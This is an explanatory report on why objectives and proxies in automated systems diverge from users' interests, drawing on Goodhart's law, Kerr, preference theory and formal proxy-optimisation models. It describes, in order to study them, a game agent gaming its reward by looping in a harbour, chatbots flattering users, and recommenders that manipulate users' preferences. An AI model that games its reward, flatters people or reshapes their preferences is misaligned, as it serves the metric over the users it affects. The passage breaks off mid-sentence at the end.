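# Aligning what automated systems optimise with what their users care about

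## Objectives, proxies and the people a system serves

An automated system optimises an objective when some quantity or condition determines its outputs, or determined how its parts were formed. A route planner usually minimises travel time. A spam filter is produced by training that minimised the share of messages sorted wrongly. Whether people write an objective down, measure it or train it into a system, it rarely captures everything the system's users want. For example, a driver may prefer a slower road that is well lit. Economists, management scholars and AI researchers have all studied this gap, mostly under different names. In AI, the work of closing it is called alignment.

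The gap between what a system optimises and what its users care about is older than machine learning. It appears in rule-based systems, which follow rules, formulas or an optimisation program that people wrote, and in learned systems, whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data or feedback.

### How a system comes to have an objective

A bank's software might block every card payment abroad above 5,000 euros. This fixed rule contains nothing to maximise, but it functions as an objective because it alone determines which payments go through.

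A scoring formula compares options by adding up points. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) described how the simplest game-playing machines of the day used one. The programmer gives a weight to pieces won or lost, their mobility and so on, and the machine plays the move with the highest total. If a captured piece counts 3 and each square of mobility counts 1, a capture that loses two squares of mobility scores 1. A move that captures nothing but gains two squares scores 2, so the machine prefers it. If the weight on captures were 5, the capture would score 3 and the machine would take the piece.

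An optimisation program searches all the plans its constraints allow and returns the one with the highest value. A bottle factory might use one to set the shifts that produce the most bottles a month with the available workers, furnace hours and glass.

A learned system uses its objective only during training. One example is a classifier that finds the tiles showing a traffic light in a CAPTCHA, the picture test that websites use to tell people from bots. Rudner and Toner (2021) explain in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that an objective function returns a large number when the model makes many errors on example pictures and a small number when it makes few. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters to reduce that number. The trained model then uses those parameters to sort new pictures without the objective function.

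A model trained by reward collects points as it acts, and training makes the actions that brought more points more likely. Rudner and Toner recount the best-known case of this going wrong. A boat in a racing video game earned the most points by looping endlessly in a harbour, where it repeatedly caught fire, and it never finished the race.

Points in that game were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure or write down. Most objectives are proxies, and many of them work. Rudner and Toner observe that many of the tasks on which machine learning has advanced most have a good-enough proxy available. A low error rate on a set of labelled pictures is a good proxy for recognising pictures in general. Predicting the next word of a text is a powerful but far from perfect proxy for giving a sensible response.

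### Wiener, Kerr and Goodhart

Wiener warned in 1960 that if a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody can step in before it has finished, people need to know beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really want. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but destroys the nation.

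The same problem occurs without machines. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, collected cases of organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. An American insurance company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones mostly kept quiet, and new clerks soon learned the informal norm "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr attributes such cases partly to managers' fondness for simple, countable standards and partly to some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. Universities, for example, reward publications because they are easier to show than good teaching.

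Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that an apparently inconsistent reward can be a sensible way to do so. In automated systems too, a mismatch between a stated aim and a measured one may be a deliberate compromise rather than a mistake.

In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation looked for a more manageable target. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the economist Charles Goodhart recalls in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that a regularity found in past statistics tends to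 break down once it is used "for control purposes". The remark was "a humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known wording is Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Strathern's version of Goodhart's law is catchier than the original, but broader than Goodhart's evidence supports. Whether optimising a proxy causes harm depends on how the proxy relates to the goal, and some proxies remain reliable under considerable optimisation.

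The mechanisms also differ. Wiener's factory goes wrong without anyone adapting to the measure, because its program follows instructions that leave out sales. Kerr's clerks do adapt to the measure. In Goodhart's account, the people under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities may ignore this when they notice it because they would like to report success. An automated system can fail in any of these ways. A ranking by clicks can favour poor articles from the first day, and it can get worse once publishers learn which headlines it favours.

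### Wish, specification and behaviour

Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification, which help locate the fault when a system disappoints. They use the example of a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug to its new place reasonably soon without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer builds in, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping a certain distance from other objects and penalises slowness and wrong placement. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini of DeepMind introduced the scheme in 2018. According to Analytics India Magazine's summary of their post, their plain name for the ideal specification is "wishes". This report calls the three levels wish, specification and behaviour.

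Scoring a system's behaviour by its specification usually shows where the fault lies. The boat in the harbour had an excellent score, so its training had worked and the points were the mistake. The same holds for a tool that Amazon developed to rate job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired before, which in effect specified "similar to past hires" when the company wanted "strong candidate". The tool reproduced the gender disparity in past hiring and marked down résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Both are cases of misspecification, in which the stated objective differs from the intended one.

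Rule-based systems mostly fail because their rules poorly express what people want. When a bank's fraud rule blocks a traveller's hotel bill of 5,200 euros, the software has followed the rule exactly, but the rule is a poor version of "stop fraud". Software can also depart from its specification because of a programming error, bad input data or a search that stops before finding the best plan. But a person can read the rule, trace the decision and find the line at fault.

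Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, point out that learned systems run on "inscrutable weights" instead of explicit instructions, and that developers train and test them on particular cases, which gives only a limited view of how they will handle others. They give the example of a car that has to recognise stop signs. A sign may be tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and the car should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer holds upside down. A model can make very few errors on its training images and still get these cases wrong. When the developer sets the right objective, in this case correct recognition, but the system does something else in new situations, the failure is called misgeneralisation.

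The border between misspecification and misgeneralisation is not sharp. The literal training objective was to make few errors on the training pictures, and the model met it, so one could also blame the choice of pictures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that a trained system does not satisfy its own learning objective in the first place. By that strict standard, even a spam filter that misses one message in a thousand fails, though few people mind. It therefore also matters how far a system falls short and what it does instead.

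Wiener's checkers machines are a small example of the step from written rules to learning. The simplest kind gave each factor in the game a fixed weight. A more advanced kind paused to review past games, worked out which weights had gone with winning, and played on with those. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer still chose which factors the machine could use but no longer set their weights, and so understood less well why it played as it did.

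### A reading app with one free slot

The difference between the levels is easier to see in a reading app that has one free slot and two articles that could fill it. The company knows how often people click on each article when the app shows it, and how often they later say it was worth reading.

| | Clicks per 1,000 showings | "Worth reading" per 1,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| Article A | 300 (30%) | 50 (5%) |
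| Article B | 100 (10%) | 90 (9%) |

Ranking by clicks favours article A, while ranking by readers' later endorsement favours article B. Over 1,000 showings, choosing A brings the company 200 more clicks, presumably because A has the better headline, but leaves 40 fewer readers glad of what they read. If only people who clicked can endorse an article, nine in ten of those who open B are satisfied, compared with one in six for A.

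Suppose the company wanted to offer good reading but specified that the app should rank by most clicks. The fault is then the mismatch between what the company wanted and what it specified, and software without bugs will keep showing A. Now suppose a learned model estimates the click rates and puts A's too low, at 8%. The app then shows B, which is an error under its specification but better for the reader. If engineers make the model more accurate, the app will show A again, because better prediction helps the reader only to the extent that the predicted quantity reflects what is good for the reader.

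Later endorsement is also a proxy, because it is an answer to a survey question. What it means for a reader to care about something is harder to define than what either column of the table measures.

### Whose wish?

So far "the wish" has belonged to whoever built the system. That person is often not the one who lives with the results. The user of the reading app is the reader, who opens it for purposes of their own. The operator is the company that runs it and sets its objective. An affected person is anybody the app's decisions bear on, whether or not they use it: the author of B, who goes unread, or somebody whom A maligns. With Amazon's résumé tool the operator was Amazon, the intended users were its recruiters, and the applicants were affected persons who never touched it. (How far recruiters relied on it in practice is unclear.)

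An objective that harms the operator is simply a mistake. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory loses money, so they have good reason to change the program, and they can do so if they learn of the problem in time.

A system can harm its user even when no one has made a mistake. If the reading app earns its money from advertisements and each click brings in a little more, then A is what the company wants, and wish, specification and behaviour all agree, but the reader loses. Rudner and Toner's discussion of social media shows how easily the operator's wish can become the standard. They presume that the ideal for a platform would be to maximise engagement (time on the site, clicks and the like) without radicalising some of its users. Engagement might not be among the things a user cares about. They also note that a system with a well-specified objective can still cause harm if its designer is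 malicious or indifferent.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which one party acts on behalf of another but has aims of its own. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that aligning AI has the same structure, and stresses that the problem comes from unequal information as well as differing aims. A customer who orders groceries online wants fresh food, while the grocer wants to sell whatever is about to expire. The customer cannot watch the grocer fill the bag. With full information, the customer could set terms that prevented the grocer from sending the older food. Readers of the app are in the customer's position because they see the article but not the rule that chose it.

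They also cannot easily tell a mistake from a preference. Kerr lists hypocrisy among the causes of bad reward systems, because sometimes the rewarder was already getting the behaviour they wanted, despite what they said officially. A company that says it wants good reading but ranks by clicks may have misspecified its objective, or it may actually want clicks. Better measurement helps if the company made a mistake, but a company that prefers clicks needs a reason to change, such as departing readers or a regulator.

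Definitions of misalignment that start from the developer's intentions miss this second case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) divides the risks of severe harm from AI into four kinds: misuse, where a user instructs the system to do harm against the developer's intent; misalignment, where the system knowingly goes against that intent; mistakes, where the system does harm without knowing; and structural risks, which arise among many parties with no single one at fault. The division suits its purpose of matching risks with technical defences, and the paper does not present it as exhaustive. A feed that wastes its readers' time as its developer intended fits none of the four well.

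Affected people are worse placed than users because they cannot leave a service they never joined. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) gives a model in which they lose even though the operator's objective works perfectly. Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with a formula fitted to honest past data, and new applicants know the formula and can inflate their figures. Each unit of some figure adds β to the score, and inflating the figure by *a* units causes the applicant a loss of *ca*²/2, measured in the same units as the score. The applicant's net gain, β*a* − *ca*²/2, is greatest at *a* = β/*c*, which raises the score by β²/*c* and causes a loss of β²/(2*c*). With β = 2 and *c* = 4, every applicant inflates the figure by half a unit, gains one point and loses half a point.

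A lender that expects this subtracts one point from every score, and its predictions are as accurate as they would be with honest figures. Each applicant has lost the equivalent of half a point for nothing. None of them would gain by stopping, because an honest applicant would now score a point too low. Hennessy and Goodhart show, for one standard way of fitting such formulas, that a planner who counted the applicants' losses would shrink the weights further than the lender does, accepting somewhat worse predictions in return for less waste. The lender has no reason to do the same, since its objective includes only prediction error.

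## What it could mean for a user to care about something

Hennessy and Goodhart could state their loan applicants' loss exactly because their model measured it in points. A reader's loss is harder to identify when the reading app shows article A, because the reader chose to click on it. Anyone who calls A the worse choice needs an account of what the reader cares about that is based on more than the click.

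### Six candidates

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists six things a system could be aligned with: a person's instructions, their intentions in giving them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if informed and rational, their interests or wellbeing, and moral values.

An example adapted from Shirali (2025), *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, shows how much these can differ. A woman opens a music service at work because she wants calm music, but out of habit she types the name of a favourite singer whose songs grip and distract her. Her literal instruction is to play that singer, while her intention is to have music she can work to. Her revealed preference, inferred from what she does, is for the singer, because she lets those songs run once they start. Her stated preference is whatever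 she answers when the service asks, perhaps "calm music". Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after thinking it over with the facts in view, including how little work she gets done while those songs play. Her interests are what is good for her whether or not she wants it, such as keeping her job.

Gabriel does not list stated preferences separately, but they should be listed separately because ratings and surveys collect them, and people's answers can differ from both their behaviour and their considered views. Gabriel's informed preferences are close to what this report calls reflective preference. Moral values mainly add the interests of other people. For example, stealing may be in a user's interest, but a system still should not help with it.

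Few researchers want a system that follows instructions literally. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Intentions are a better guide, but Gabriel points out that they can be misinformed or harmful, and that a fast system will often have to act when the person has not formed an intention.

The other candidates are harder to choose between. Someone might open a video feed for a ten-minute break, scroll for an hour and regret it. Their revealed preference, inferred from their behaviour, favours more of the same videos, but their original intention, their answer to a survey the next morning, their considered view and their need for sleep all favour stopping sooner.

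Someone has decided to put their savings into a friend's failing restaurant, and asks a chatbot to tell them it is a good idea. The literal instruction is to agree, but the intention is unclear, because people ask such questions both for comfort and to check their thinking. The user's rating of the reply does not settle which they wanted. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated flattering advice as better and trusted its source more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This may reflect a weakness of short-term ratings, or a lasting human wish to defer to someone else. In the restaurant case, the user's stated preference and behaviour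 both favour reassurance, and only their financial interest or a later, better-informed judgement favours a frank answer.

A third person had no interest in conspiracy theories when they joined a video service. After a year of recommendations, they watch conspiracy videos daily, tell surveys that they love them, and would say the same after careful thought. Their revealed, stated and reflective preferences now agree. If something has gone wrong, we can tell only by looking at what this person used to want, or at what is in their interests.

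### One user, two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a mathematical model of people who scroll through a feed and regret it. They compare the feed to a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest who has emptied the bowl may want the host to refill it or may hope the host will move it, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. To isolate this problem, they assume that the platform's operator wants only to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. The platform can then serve its users badly even though the operator's goals don't conflict with theirs.

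In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. With probability *p* the item appeals to it, and the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. While it is still interested, an item is worth *v* to it on average. After each item its interest continues with probability *q*, and once its interest has ended, further items are worth nothing to it. Viewing any item, before or after that point, means giving up whatever the user would otherwise be doing, which is worth *W*.

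A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and brings a net value of *v* − *W* per item. The unwanted part lasts for as long as the impulsive self stays hooked, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and loses *W* per item. Adding the parts gives the expected session length *T* and the expected net value to the user *S*:

*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

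*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, and both are zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the moreishness of the content. With *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1, four feeds compare as follows.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net value to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*p* = 0, *q* = 0.9) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
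| More lasting interest (*p* = 0, *q* = 13/14) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Moreish (*p* = 0.8, *q* = 0.9) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Very moreish (*p* = 5/6, *q* = 0.9) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

Sessions on the original feed last 10 items. They grow to 14 if the content holds the user's real interest for longer, in which case the user gains 2, or if it becomes moreish, in which case the user loses 4. A platform that sees only session lengths cannot tell which has happened. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches 5/6, where the user gets nothing out of them. At any higher *p* the user stays away altogether, so a heavy user appears to the platform to quit without warning.

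Moreish content can be good for the user, because tempting items may also be better. Suppose an item's average value rises with its moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + 0.4*p*, while *q* stays at 0.9. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens the session from 10 items to 11 and lifts its net value from 5 to 6. As *p* rises further, sessions keep getting longer but their net value falls, reaching zero at a *p* of about 0.9.

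Kleinberg and colleagues also prove more generally that if the most engaging content is not the most valuable, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or hold people's interest for longer with less value per item. A long series of instructional videos does the latter when one short video would have been enough. But if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement serves users almost as well as possible.

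Kleinberg and colleagues state that the model assumes the reflective self's judgement is the true one. This assumption suits a user who regrets an hour spent scrolling, but it is less suited to someone who thinks all leisure is a waste and is happier for sometimes ignoring that overly severe view. The model also treats users as static, so it does not cover people whose tastes the service has changed.

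### When users can steer

A user who knows their own weakness could try to train the feed by refusing what tempts them. Shirali worked out when this benefits the user. In Shirali's model, the reflective self decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. The service aims for long engagement and infers what sort of user it has from what they accept and refuse.

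Suppose the listener at work gets a value of 8 whenever she accepts the singer and 10 whenever she accepts calm music, but the singer keeps her listening twice as long. Most other users are happy with the singer, so the service offers the singer first. If she always accepts, she gets 8 at every step. If she refuses, she gets nothing at that step, but the refusal shows the service what she wants and it switches to calm music, worth 10 a step. Both choices total 40 after five steps, so refusing is better for her only if she looks further ahead than that.

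In general, the user's horizon must exceed *r*_b/(*r*_b − *r*_a), where *r*_b is the better item's value and *r*_a is the tempting item's value. Shirali gives later steps gradually less weight instead of cutting them off, and defines the horizon accordingly. The closer the two values are, the more patience the user needs. For values of 9.5 and 10, the threshold is 20 steps. A less patient user keeps accepting the tempting item, and her behaviour advances the service's objective.

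A button for showing disinterest lowers the threshold, even if pressing it is a nuisance. Suppose pressing it takes 1 off the value she gets. She can reveal her aim with the button and still accept the singer up to half the time. If she accepted more often, the service would get more engagement from the singer than from calm music, even after she had revealed her aim. Her first step is now worth about 4 − 1 = 3 to her instead of nothing, and the threshold falls from 5 steps to 3.5.

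How hard it is for her to steer the service also depends on other listeners. If enough of them share her aim, the service offers calm music from the start. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the service knows their strategies. Real users and services have to learn this, which presumably makes steering harder.

Users can also steer a system by telling it what they want. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that lets people state and refine their preferences inside a social media feed. Participants said they were more mindful of what they watched, and they made 73 of their 92 refinements without leaving the feed. But when they asked to avoid something, such as violent or AI-generated videos, their feeds did not match the request significantly better than a comparison group's feeds did.

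### The case for going by what people do

Still, a major advantage of revealed preference is that the data is easy to collect. People produce behavioural data anyway, whereas few will answer questions. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied the film site MovieLens, which asked its members to predict their ratings of films they had not seen. Members left 98.8% of the 3 million prompts unanswered.

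Behaviour is also hard to fake. Anyone can say in a survey that they like documentaries, but watching one takes up an evening. And a designer who relies on behaviour does not have to decide what is good for other people. If a service replaced the crime shows its subscribers watch with the documentaries they say they want, and they cancelled, it would be odd to insist that they had got what they cared about. AI companies take this objection to paternalism seriously. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic says it wants them to treat users as "intelligent adults capable of deciding what is good for them".

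Chen and colleagues measured how useful the rare answers were. They found 551 cases in which a member predicted their rating of a film, then rated it at least a day later. The members' predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the later ratings, against 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for three recommenders that the researchers trained themselves. Adding the member's prediction to all the information available to the automated systems cut the squared error by 26%. However, the automated systems did as well or better on old films with many ratings, and there was no statistically significant difference between the trained recommenders and the member at ranking that member's films. The sample also includes only people who answered and then rated the film. Still, the results suggest that a few questions about specific items can be worth asking even if nearly everyone ignores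 them.

Although behaviour is hard to fake, even honest behaviour can be ambiguous. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the formula that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices. The probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the expected utility of the option and β measures how reliably the person picks better options. But exp(β*U*) does not change if both β and *U* change sign. Someone who reliably pursues what they like therefore makes the same choices as someone with opposite preferences who reliably pursues what they dislike. Nobody believes the second description fits most people, but ruling it out requires an assumption about human rationality, and the usual assumption fails for the scroller. Gabriel adds that choices reveal little about situations people rarely face, such as emergencies.

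Gabriel's main objection is that even a correctly inferred preference may not deserve much weight. Ignorance or addiction leads people to want things that harm them. People also have preferences about how others should live. They adapt to deprivation, so someone who has had few opportunities may ask for little.

The charge of paternalism is weak against systems that follow users' reflective preferences, because the user remains the judge. Respecting an adult's choices includes respecting the choice to set a time limit, and a feed that counts every minute of scrolling as a vote favours that adult's impulses over their reflective judgement. The charge is stronger against systems that serve users' interests, because somebody else may overrule the user. Gabriel replies that people disagree less about wellbeing than about most ethical questions, since nearly everyone counts health, security, education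 and relationships as part of it. That seems right for serious harm, but it gives little help in deciding whether an hour of videos was well spent.

Some behaviour is also better evidence than other behaviour of what users value. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to start a session, but the impulsive self prolongs it. Whether people come back, renew a subscription or switch on break reminders is therefore better evidence of what they value than how long they stay in a session. A defender of revealed preference can accept this and choose more carefully which behaviour to rely on.

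### When the system changes what people want

A user's preferences may change while the system is learning them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn. When learning a fact would change someone's mind, a system can aim at what they would want if they already knew it. But preferences can also drift, or change because someone takes up an art in order to come to appreciate it or adapts to addictive surroundings. In these cases the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, so a system can't choose between them by asking what an informed person would want.

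*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such changes formally. Each of the system's actions can change a person's state of mind, and the person may then score the same action differently. In one example, a system can show conspiracy videos to Bob. The first showing scores −100 because he hates them, but it also converts him, so each later showing scores +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, will convert him whenever it plans that far ahead.

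Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules about whose verdict should count, and found a flaw in each:

- Counting satisfaction at each moment converts Bob.
- Counting only his final verdict also rewards converting him, and ignores the man he was.
- Counting only his initial verdict protects him if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a believer, the system will keep him one even after he begins to doubt.
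- Counting the preferences he would have developed without the system gives up on helping him to better ones.
- Forbidding the system to influence his preferences at all often leaves it with nothing to do.
- Planning only one step ahead still allows clickbait, which pleases now and destroys trust later.
- Picking one state of mind as the correct one means that somebody has to pick it.
- Requiring that the system be at least as good as no system in the eyes of every self Bob could become rules out harm by any of their standards. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes.

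Optimising for a user's initial preferences can also leave the user unhappy. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a story adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that optimised for his present ambition would urge him to become a poet and to remain one even though he was unhappy.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with the standard of a good assistant as the final target for general-purpose assistants. They think preferences work well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, because people know how they weigh price against quality. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the person wants, helps them make an informed choice without claiming to know which option is best, and lets their values grow without manipulating them. With the would-be restaurant investor, it would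 probably ask about the accounts, state the risk plainly and leave the decision to the user. It would neither applaud the plan nor refuse to discuss it. For this case, the proposal works better than any single kind of preference.

It works less well for the person whose tastes have changed, because it forbids manipulation without saying what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clearly separated legitimate from illegitimate changes of value, and they want society to decide what good assistance is. This brings back the question of paternalism, now about who writes the standard. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved the problem in theory. It seems safe to conclude that a user's present approval is poor evidence in favour of a system that produced that approval.

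### What each candidate lets one measure

Every candidate meaning of "care about" allows some measurement. An engineer who works on recommendations might disagree, and object that without a number nobody can tell whether a change brings the system closer to what users care about. The engineer might add that users surely prefer the current recommendations to random ones, but that is a low bar.

| Candidate | What one could measure | Main weakness |
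|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Share of requests carried out as worded | Midas's wish would pass |
| Intention | Share of results accepted without correction or a repeated request | Users miss faults, and may intend harm |
| Revealed preference | Session length, return visits, renewals | Some use is unwanted |
| Stated preference | Ratings, and forecasts checked against later ratings | Few people answer, and flattery rates well |
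| Reflective preference | Time spent against time wanted, and regret some days later | The system may have shaped the reflection |
| Interests | Sleep, health or debts, compared with similar people who do not use the system | Somebody else chooses the list |

Under the two-selves model, a little survey data can make plentiful behavioural data easier to interpret. If users report that they wanted to see 10 items and the logs show 14, the excess of 4 is an estimate of *p*/(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.8 and the content is very moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted use, since a person who never opens the app has none. They suggest using surveys to find out when engagement can be trusted. If satisfaction rises with session length, the platform can rely on its behavioural data. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and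 moreish. Break reminders are another test, because people who leave immediately after one in large numbers were probably no longer enjoying themselves.

A measure suited to one account of what users care about can penalise progress on another. *SteerEval* (2026), which tests how well users can steer recommenders in plain language, points out that the standard accuracy test measures whether a system predicts the next item a user will interact with. If a user asks for fewer crime shows and then watches one anyway, a recommender that honoured the request scores worse on this test, even though the user might consider its recommendations improved.

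Detecting a change in tastes requires measuring them more than once. When people join, a service could ask what they hope to get from it and what they want to avoid, then ask again a year later. It could also compare their answers with those of people who joined at the same time but received a different feed. Bob's conversion would appear as a difference between his two sets of answers, and the comparison group would help show how much of that difference the feed had caused.

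## When optimising a proxy makes things worse

Every measure of what users care about leaves something out. Session length, for example, doesn't show whether users regret the time they spent, and a survey that asks about regret still misses lost sleep. Many incomplete measures still serve their purpose, so researchers have tried to work out when an omission does damage. Their models compare a proxy with true utility, which measures how good an outcome is by everything that matters to the user. Nobody can write down a real person's true utility, but researchers can still prove, under stated assumptions, what happens to it when a system maximises a proxy instead.

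### What happens to the features a proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes the state of the world as a list of features, each a number with a minimum value. True utility rises with every feature. The proxy rises with some features and does not depend on the rest, called the unmentioned features. Raising any feature takes more resources, and the system cannot reach states that require more than a set limit, so it cannot raise everything at once.

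One of their examples is a recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True utility is the sum of these four features, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but community wellbeing is extremely hard, so the designer's proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

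Suppose the proxy is the sum of revenue and quality, and no feature can fall below zero. The feed starts with revenue and quality at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, which uses the whole budget (1 + 1 + 49 + 49) and gives a true utility of 16. As the system moves resources towards revenue and quality, true utility can rise to 20, with all four features at 5. The proxy is then only 10, and it can keep rising to about 14.1, with revenue and quality at about 7.1 each and the other two features at zero. At that point true utility has fallen to about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

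Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles in a state where the proxy is as high as the limit allows, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum. If an unmentioned feature were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, freeing resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not already have been at its highest.

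Including more features in the proxy can help, even though the theorem still holds. If the recommender's proxy were the sum of any three of the four features, the omitted one would still fall to zero, but the final state would be worth 17.3, better than the start.

The proof assumes that lowering any feature frees resources for the others. This is often realistic, since an editor who spends an hour less checking facts can use it to write headlines. The assumption fails when a feature the proxy leaves out supports one it includes. For example, a subscription service that counts renewals cannot let quality drop to nothing, because its subscribers would leave.

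### Two starting points

The theorem shows where unmentioned features end up, but this does not have to be bad. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), illustrates this with only two features, *x* and *y*, which could stand for happiness and beauty. True utility is *x* + *y*. The proxy is *x* alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is

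2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

so each further unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The best state has both features at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. A system that maximises the proxy ends with *y* at 0 and *x* at about 4.25, which is worth 4.25.

If the world starts with both features at 3, it is worth 6, and maximising the proxy loses 1.75. If it starts with both at 2, it is worth 4, and maximising the same proxy gains 0.25.

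The route a system takes also matters. The table shows one that starts at (3, 3), uses up the spare resources, and then gives up beauty to increase happiness.

| | *x* (proxy) | *y* | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of *y* given up | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units given up | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| All of *y* given up | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

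Giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness, but the system still does it because its objective gives beauty no weight. From (2, 2), the system could first raise *x* to 4, which brings true utility to 6, and then follow the last two rows of the table. True utility would end slightly higher than it started but well below its peak.

Neth defines proxy failure as a case where maximising a proxy eventually lowers true utility, and gives two measures of the loss. Ideal proxy loss is the true utility of the best possible state minus that of the state the proxy leads to, here 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40. It helps decide whether to work on a better objective, which is worthwhile if the effort of finding and maximising true utility would lower utility by less than 2.40. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the starting state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. It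 is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2), and helps decide whether to run the system at all.

### When the end state is bad

Neth sets out the general argument against maximising a proxy in three lines:

1. Maximising the proxy drives all unmentioned features to their minimum.
2. It is bad if all unmentioned features are at their minimum.
3. Therefore, maximising the proxy is bad.

The theorem establishes line 1, so the dispute is about line 2.

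Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell support it with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. For any level of true utility, the set of states that are worth at least that much and that the resource limit allows, ignoring the features' minimum values, must be compact. This means that the set contains its boundary and does not stretch off to infinity. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction either exceeds the resource limit or leads to a bad result. Diminishing returns tend to produce this, because moving more resources into one feature does less and less good.

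Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that Compactness is equivalent to this claim: for any level of true utility, however low, any incomplete proxy and any feature the proxy omits, full optimisation pushes true utility to that level or below if the feature's minimum is low enough. In Neth's example, if beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the system would lower it to −10 to raise *x* from 4.25 to 4.32, and true utility would end at −5.68.

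Neth objects that Compactness is too weak in one way. It shows that optimisation would be harmful if the minimum values were low enough, but they may not be. The example satisfies Compactness, yet a world that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because the trade stops when beauty reaches its minimum of zero.

In another way, Compactness is too strong, because it excludes any true utility that has a worst possible level. Suppose an S-shaped function squeezes *x* + *y* into the range from 0 to 1. The new utility ranks all states as before, and the system still ends in the same corner, where utility is lower than at (3, 3). But Compactness now fails, because every state has a utility of at least 0 and the set of feasible states is unbounded. A condition for proxy failure should not require that things can get infinitely bad, since there is presumably a limit to how much worse a news feed can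 make someone's evening.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

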